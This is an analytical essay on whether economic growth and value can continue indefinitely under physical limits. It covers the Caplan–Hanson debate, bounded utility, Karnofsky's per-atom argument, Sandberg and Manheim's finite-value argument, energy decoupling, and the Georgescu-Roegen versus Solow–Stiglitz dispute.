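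Delaying departure matters much less than the speed of the ships. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, but that is only one part in five billion of the galaxies that can be reached, and losing 1% of them would take 50 million years. Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes ships faster, or success more likely, by even one part in five billion. A civilisation that wanted to reach as much of the universe as possible would therefore have almost no reason to accept extra risk to grow faster now.

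In about 150 billion years, light will no longer be able to travel from our group of 55 galaxies to neighbouring groups. Each group will then be what *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) calls an "island universe", and its inhabitants will be able to use only the matter and energy within it.

These distances depend on the standard model of dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion. Measurements agree with the model to within about 10%, but Ord warns that the question is not settled. If the acceleration eventually stopped, ships might be able to reach an unlimited number of galaxies. They still could not travel faster than light, so growth would continue to slow towards zero.

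## Whether value can keep growing when matter and energy cannot

An economy can't keep doubling its use of matter and energy, because it can't expand faster than light. But GDP measures value, and people can value one arrangement of the same atoms far more than another, such as a novel over a telephone directory printed on as much paper. Value might therefore keep growing after the use of matter and energy has stopped growing.

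### The exchange between Caplan and Hanson

In September 2009 Robin Hanson wrote that growth could not continue at familiar rates for another ten thousand years, because people would eventually learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms and the speed of light would limit the supply of atoms. The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed on the blog Econlib (2009). He expected working virtual reality within a century and asked why growth of 1% or even 10% a year could not then continue forever in simulations. "Economics is about value, not matter," he wrote. If people accept virtual goods in place of real ones, a shortage of atoms does not have to stop them from having whatever they want. Computing power might run short too, but Caplan thought few people would care whether a simulation was accurate down to the microscopic level.

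Hanson answered with a calculation in *Limits To Growth*, a blog post that shares its title with the 1972 report. He took the world economy to double every 15 years, which makes 667 doublings in 10,000 years, or growth by a factor of

2^667 ≈ 10^200.

Our galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms and holds most of the mass within a million light years. Even if people could use all of those atoms, an economy 10^200 times the size of today's would require each atom to support 10^130 economies like today's. With roughly ten billion people in each, every atom would support 10^140 people at today's average living standard, or one person 10^140 times richer than that average. Slower growth only postpones the problem. An economy that doubled once a century for a million years would grow by a factor of about 10^3010.

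Hanson thought it physically impossible to create so many worthwhile lives per atom, even with quantum computers. The remaining possibility was that individuals could become very rich. He imagined somebody at subsistence level who can either take today's average income, 20 times higher, for certain or roll 69 ten-sided dice. If every die shows a 1, their living standard becomes 10^140 times subsistence, and otherwise they gain nothing. A person whose satisfaction rises with the square root of income would choose the dice. Hanson could not believe that any experience is good enough to make people give up a large, certain improvement for such a tiny chance of it.

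Caplan replied in a second Econlib post, imagining a universe that contains one person and one excellent virtual reality machine, in which whatever the person thinks happens. He asked why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours. Hanson then asked what the person would give up for the simulation if they started with something like our standard of living. Would they stake half their income on an arbitrarily small chance of playing god, or live on half their income for most of their life in return for spending a tiny fraction of it in the simulation? If they refused, the simulation would not be infinitely valuable to them.

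### How the odds depend on the utility function

Economists describe how satisfaction depends on consumption c with a utility function, u(c). In a risky choice, they usually assume that people multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. For a person at subsistence, where c is 1, Hanson's dice are then the better choice if the chance of winning is greater than

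[u(20) − u(1)] / [u(10^140) − u(1)].

The answer varies enormously with the utility function.

| Utility of consumption c | Smallest chance of winning that beats a certain 20-fold rise |
|---|---|
| √c | 1 in 3 × 10^69 |
| Fourth root of c | 1 in 9 × 10^34 |
| ln c | 1 in 108 |
| −1/c | 95 in 100 |

Hanson used the first two functions. But most estimates of η, the term in the Ramsey formula for saving that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, are between 1 and 2, which correspond to the last two rows. With ln c, the 10^140-fold living standard is worth about 108 times as much as the step from subsistence to today's average, which is hard to imagine but no longer absurd.

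The dice example therefore makes it implausible that people would value a rise in living standards by a factor of 10^140 as Hanson's functions imply, but it doesn't prove that such a rise is impossible. Estimates of η don't settle the question either, because they come from people with ordinary incomes.

### Bounded utility

A utility function is bounded if no amount of consumption can raise it above some fixed level. The function −1/c is an example, because it gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it. A person who consumes 1 has a utility of −1 and can gain at most 1. Raising consumption tenfold brings utility to −0.1, which achieves 90% of the possible gain. Another tenfold rise achieves only a further 9% of the possible gain.

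For any η above 1, an x-fold rise in consumption captures a share of the possible gain equal to

1 − x^(1 − η).

The function −1/c corresponds to an η of 2.

| Rise in consumption | η = 1.1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 21% | 68% | 90% |
| 100-fold | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000-fold | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10-billion-fold | 90% | 99.999% | almost 100% |

If η is 2 and everyone's consumption doubled each year, people would get 90% of the possible gain in utility in a little over three years. If η is 1.1, it would take 33 years. If η is exactly 1, utility is ln c, which has no maximum, and each doubling adds the same amount. Present estimates of η are too rough to distinguish these cases.

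The economist Robert Aumann argued on other grounds that utility should have a maximum. According to *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, he reasoned that without one, some prize would always be good enough that a person would give up a long and happy life for a tiny chance of winning it. Aumann found this very unreasonable, much as Hanson did in his dice example. This is a good argument about sensible human preferences, but it can't show that every possible mind has bounded utility.

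Bounded utility also helps make sense of Caplan's one-person universe. Suppose the person has an income of 1 and a utility of −1/c, and the machine gives them the maximum utility of zero. No finite amount of ordinary consumption would be as good, so Caplan is right that their standard of living is infinitely higher. But if they had to stake half their income for a chance at the machine, losing would lower their utility to −2, so they would accept the gamble only if the chance of winning was above 50%. Living standards measured in equivalent consumption can therefore rise without limit while the improvement in a person's life stays finite and fairly modest.

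### Karnofsky's perfect year

Karnofsky's limit of 8,200 years for 2% growth comes from the same argument. By then the economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size, so every atom in the galaxy would have to support several of today's world economies.

Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* asks what life would be like in such an economy. He assumes, very generously, that the best single second of a person's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. He then imagines a perfect year, in which every second is as good as that one. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the perfect year is worth 3 × 10^7 times annual world output. (Karnofsky writes 3 × 10^8, which is a slip.)

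If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, their total value would be 3 × 10^77 times today's output. Growth of 2% a year would reach that level in about 9,000 years, compared with Karnofsky's figure of 9,150. After another 1,200 years at the same rate, each atom would have to be a person whose year was worth 20 billion times as much as a perfect one.

One step in this argument is weak. Karnofsky says the best second can't be worth more than a year's world output, because that output includes it. But GDP includes only what producers supply, and many of the best moments in people's lives have no price.

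*This can go on pt 2* objects to a different step in Karnofsky's argument, where he tests the idea of an experience worth 10^71 times annual world output by asking whether anyone would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of it. It points out that GDP per head is more than twice as high in the United States as in Greece, but few Greeks would play Russian roulette with half the chambers loaded to emigrate. Happiness does not rise in proportion to income, and people don't risk death in proportion to happiness. Karnofsky himself calls the assumption of risk neutrality "iffy".

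This is a fair objection to the test, but if welfare rises so much more slowly than output, thousands of years of further growth might add little to anyone's life.

The essay also argues that a limit on growth would be strange because physics would need a constant for the greatest value an atom can have. But a limit can exist without a constant of nature. For example, there is a shortest route through any thousand towns, although physics has no constant for its length.

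In a forum discussion, Karnofsky accepted that the argument from atoms is an "intuition pump" and not airtight. His better argument is that if people learned how to arrange matter to produce astronomical value, they would probably do it quickly, so the economy would jump in size and then stop growing. Steady growth of 2% a year for ten thousand years would require discoveries to arrive at just the right pace throughout, and the only evidence for such a pace is a trend a couple of centuries old.

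### One person's welfare and the total

Even if each person's welfare has a maximum, total welfare can keep growing as long as the population does. If N people each have a welfare of at most U above some zero point, the total is at most N × U, a limit that rises with N.

Digital minds could make N very large. At the Landauer limit, the Sun's output could power the equivalent of about 10^31 human brains, or 10^21 for every person alive now. The number of minds would take about 2,450 years to reach that level if it grew 2% a year, but only 70 years if it doubled annually. Total welfare could keep growing long after each person had almost everything they could want. Its growth would then slow along with growth in the energy supply, unless each mind could run on much less energy.

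People would also have to choose between using computing power to run more minds and using it to improve the lives of existing ones, as a reader pointed out under Caplan's first post. Hanson expects it to go to more minds. Once the economy grows more slowly than population can, income per person has to fall, and he sees nothing that would stop the fall before subsistence level.

In a later Econlib post, Caplan agrees with this for flesh-and-blood people, but not for simulated lives. He adds that subsistence might be pleasant. Children would be so expensive that the average person could afford to raise only two, but entertainment, art and virtual reality could still be excellent and cheap, and anyone who had one child fewer could buy a great deal of them. As Caplan understands him, Hanson cares about total welfare and so would not consider this forecast gloomy.

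Multiplying welfare per mind by the number of minds assumes that a large mind has no more welfare than many small ones with the same total computing power. One participant in the discussion of Karnofsky's essay doubts this and suggests that a mind with a million times the computing power of a brain might have far more than a million times the welfare. If so, a limit on energy would restrict total welfare much less tightly, but nobody has evidence either way.

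### Atoms, states and value

The number of atoms is a poor measure of what an economy could create. If each atom can be in one of two states, n atoms have 2^n possible arrangements, so 665 atoms have more than 10^200. Each atom may also hold much more than one bit. *This can go on pt 2* gives a theoretical limit of 4 million bits for a hydrogen atom. *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009), a reply to Hanson, also looks for more room for growth than his count of atoms allows.

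But a huge number of possible arrangements doesn't guarantee huge value. There are more possible novels than atoms in the galaxy, but the best possible novel may be only somewhat better than the best existing one.

In a 2009 comment on Hanson's post, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed to physicists' conjecture that any region of space has a finite number of distinguishable states. If each state has a finite value, there must be a highest value. But this doesn't tell us how high that value is, or how fast it rises as the region gets larger. Ord also left open the possibility that some arrangement of matter has infinite value.

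Participants in the forum discussion tried to derive a limit on growth from the amount of information the galaxy can physically hold, which is at most about 4 × 10^106 bits. Even if today's whole economy used only one bit, 2% annual growth in the number of bits would reach this limit in 12,395 years. The limit applies to GDP only if value is proportional to information. If each extra bit could double the total value, the limit would not restrict growth for any length of time that matters.

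### Sandberg and Manheim on the upper limit of value

The most careful attempt at a proof is by Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the upper limit of value?* They argue that the value at stake in any decision must be finite, based on these premises:

- Present physics is broadly right, so the region that people can reach is finite in size and will support life and computing for only a finite time.
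- Minds work entirely by physical processes.
- Value depends on the state of the physical world, or on what physical brains can conceive.
- Only value that a decision can affect is relevant to it.

A finite region has a finite number of possible states. If a person can rank these states, the best one is a finite number of steps above the worst. But a ranking doesn't measure how much better one state is than another, so evaluating risky choices also requires numerical values.

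Some people would say that certain things are infinitely better than others, for example that no number of blueberries is worth a human life. Sandberg and Manheim show that finite numbers can represent these preferences. Suppose there are three goods, with at most nine units of each, and any amount of the first is better than any amount of the others. Giving them weights of 100, 10 and 1 makes the total work like a three-digit number, where the hundreds digit matters most. With at most M units of each good, the weights are (M + 1)², M + 1 and 1. The paper gives the first weight as M² + 1, which is too small. If M is nine, that weight is 82, so nine units of the second good, worth 90, would outweigh one unit of the first. The paper's conclusion still holds with the corrected weight.

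Choices involving tiny probabilities could also imply infinite value. If a person would give up a certain gain for any chance of some outcome, however small, that outcome must have infinite value to them. Sandberg and Manheim reply that a probability is meaningless for decisions if no possible evidence could convince the person that the event had happened. They suggest that the number of quantum states of the visible universe, about e^(10^123), limits how strong evidence can be.

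If the premises hold, this is a strong argument that value is finite, and it answers Ord's last point. But it doesn't help predict when growth will end, because an economy growing at 2% a year would take about 5 × 10^124 years to grow by a factor of e^(10^123). The conclusion also depends on physics that the authors concede could be wrong. They also concede that even a small probability of infinite value makes the expected value infinite.

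For a nearer limit, they consider the next 100,000 years, roughly the time light takes to cross the galaxy. Growth of 2% a year would multiply output by 10^860 in that time. They compare this with the return humanity would get by investing everything it has and ending up with the whole galaxy.

| What the galaxy becomes | Average return per year |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, at about $5 a milligram | 0.075% |
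| People who each produce $1 million a year | 0.08% |
| People who each produce today's world output every year | 0.1% |
| People who each produce 10^100 dollars a year | 0.3% |

(The paper values humanity's present wealth at $50 quadrillion, ten times what its own assumptions imply, but correcting this changes the returns by only about 0.002 percentage points.)

Judging by the table, 2% growth over such a period looks hopeless, because each of the galaxy's 4 × 10^40 people would eventually have to produce about 10^833 dollars a year. But the paper assumes how much value each person produces and doesn't derive a maximum from physics.

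The claim that long-run growth can be no faster than t³, the rate at which the reachable volume expands, also follows only if there is a fixed limit on the value of each kilogram or cubic metre. The number of possible states rises exponentially with the information that a region can hold, so a limit based on states alone would allow value to grow even faster than exponentially. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) makes only the weaker claim that it may be impossible for any directly measurable quantity to grow without limit in our universe.

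### The record of decoupling

An economy would reach the limits on energy use on Earth long before it filled the galaxy. With a fixed energy supply, GDP could keep growing only through absolute decoupling, in which GDP rises while total energy use stays level or falls. So far the world as a whole has achieved only relative decoupling, in which each dollar of output takes less energy but total energy use still rises.

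Tupy and Pooley argue in *How Dematerialization Is Changing the World* (Cato Unbound, 2021) that growth can come from "smartness" instead of size, as when small personal computers replaced mainframes. In *Degrowth, Not Efficiency, Is What Matters* (Cato Unbound, 2021), Kallis answers that the climate responds to total carbon emissions, not emissions per dollar. He accepts that a few rich countries have cut their emissions while growing, but says the cuts are far too slow and were possible only because the Great Recession held back growth.

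Carbon emissions are only a rough guide to physical limits. A country that replaces coal with solar power cuts its emissions without necessarily using less energy. National figures can also overstate decoupling. Murphy cites a study of Switzerland which found that much of the country's apparent decoupling came from moving industry abroad.

The speed of decoupling matters most for an automated economy. To grow with constant energy use, an economy has to cut the energy per unit of output at the same rate as it grows. Murphy's fit to the world data gives a decline of 1.1% a year, about half of what 2% growth would need. An economy that doubled every year would need a rate of 0.69 per year, 63 times Murphy's figure. After ten years, each unit of output would have to use a thousandth of the energy it used at the start.

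More efficient machines could provide only a small part of this growth. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. Almost all the growth would have to come from better products that use no more energy than the old ones. That is conceivable, but nothing in the historical record suggests that quality can improve so fast.

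### Murphy's argument from prices

Murphy argues that GDP growth would stop soon after energy use stopped growing, even if decoupling had no technical limit. Suppose energy, food and materials make up half of the economy when their supply stops growing, and GDP keeps growing tenfold each century. These necessities would be only 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. They would be almost free, even though people could not live without them or produce more of them. One person could buy the whole supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that their prices would settle at some level above zero and the rest of the economy would then stop growing too.

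As an illustration, he supposes that activities that need few resources can never exceed 75% of the economy. After physical growth ended, the economy could at most double, which would take 30 years at 2.3% a year.

The weak point is that spending on energy can rise even if the quantity of energy is fixed. If people spend 10% of their income on energy, and its price rises as fast as their income, they can keep spending 10% forever. Energy then never becomes nearly free, and output of everything else can still grow.

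Whether value can keep growing when energy cannot depends on the elasticity of substitution between energy and everything else (S). The table uses the same CES function as for thinking and physical work. Energy starts at 10% of spending and its quantity stays fixed, while S grows a thousandfold.

| Elasticity (σ) | Growth in total output | Energy's share of spending | Limit on total output |
|---|---|---|---|
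| 0.5 | 9.9-fold | 99% | 10-fold |
| 1 | 501-fold | 10% | None |
| 2 | 816-fold | 0.4% | None |

Murphy's claim that a scarce necessity can't become almost free is evidence against the last row but not the middle one, so it does not prove that growth must end. His conclusion does hold in the first row, but for the opposite reason: energy becomes so expensive that it takes nearly all spending.

Economists who expect growth to continue rely on substitution and quality. People can replace travel with video calls, and a better film or medicine may take no more energy to produce than a worse one. Statisticians try to count such improvements as extra output. But people need some minimum of food and heat, which keeps the elasticity low for the poorest. "Everything else" also takes energy, even when it consists of software, so S could not grow a thousandfold unless the energy used per unit of value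 fell almost as much. The Landauer limit leaves room for ordinary chips to become a few million times more energy-efficient. Caplan and Hanson disagreed about how much more value each operation could produce, which is still unknown.

### Georgescu-Roegen against Solow and Stiglitz

Economists had argued since the 1970s about whether machinery and labour can substitute for natural resources. In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen described production as turning useful energy and concentrated materials into waste heat and scattered waste. He argued that more machinery or labour can't remove the need for resources, because both act on resources and depend on them.

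Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz published models in 1974 with a much more hopeful result. They used a production function of the form

Q = K^α × R^β × L^γ,

where K is capital, R the flow of natural resources and L labour. Its elasticity of substitution is 1. Solow showed that an economy with a finite stock of resources, a constant population and capital that never wears out could maintain its consumption forever if α is larger than β. It would use fewer resources each year and make up for them with more capital. Stiglitz added technical progress at a rate λ and population growth at a rate n, and found that consumption per head need not fall if λ is at least βn. With β at 0.1 and population growing by 1% a year, progress of only 0.1% a year would be enough.

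With α at 0.3 and β at 0.1, an economy could cut its use of resources to a thousandth and keep output the same by using ten times as much capital. Georgescu-Roegen rejected this as a conjuring trick. The extra capital has to be made of something, and ten times as many furnaces could not make the same steel from a thousandth of the ore.

He was clearly right about physical output. Making a kilogram of iron takes at least a kilogram of iron from ore, and extra furnaces can't lower the minimum energy needed to separate it. An elasticity of 1 therefore can't hold for steel as resources fall to zero. But Q in the models stands for economic value, which can also come from lighter designs, other materials and better services. The laws of thermodynamics don't set a minimum amount of matter for a dollar of value. Nor does entropy require the economy to run down soon, because sunlight will supply useful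 energy for billions of years. The amount of that energy available each year is limited, however, which limits the scale of physical production.

Solow and Stiglitz proved what follows from their production function, but no law of nature guarantees that real economies obey it. When the ecological economist Herman Daly revived the dispute in 1997, Stiglitz replied that such models were meant for the next 50 or 60 years, not for eternity. At 2% growth, output roughly triples in that time, and substitution on that scale has many precedents. An economy that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about 10^15 in 50 years, far outside the range for which Stiglitz defended the models.
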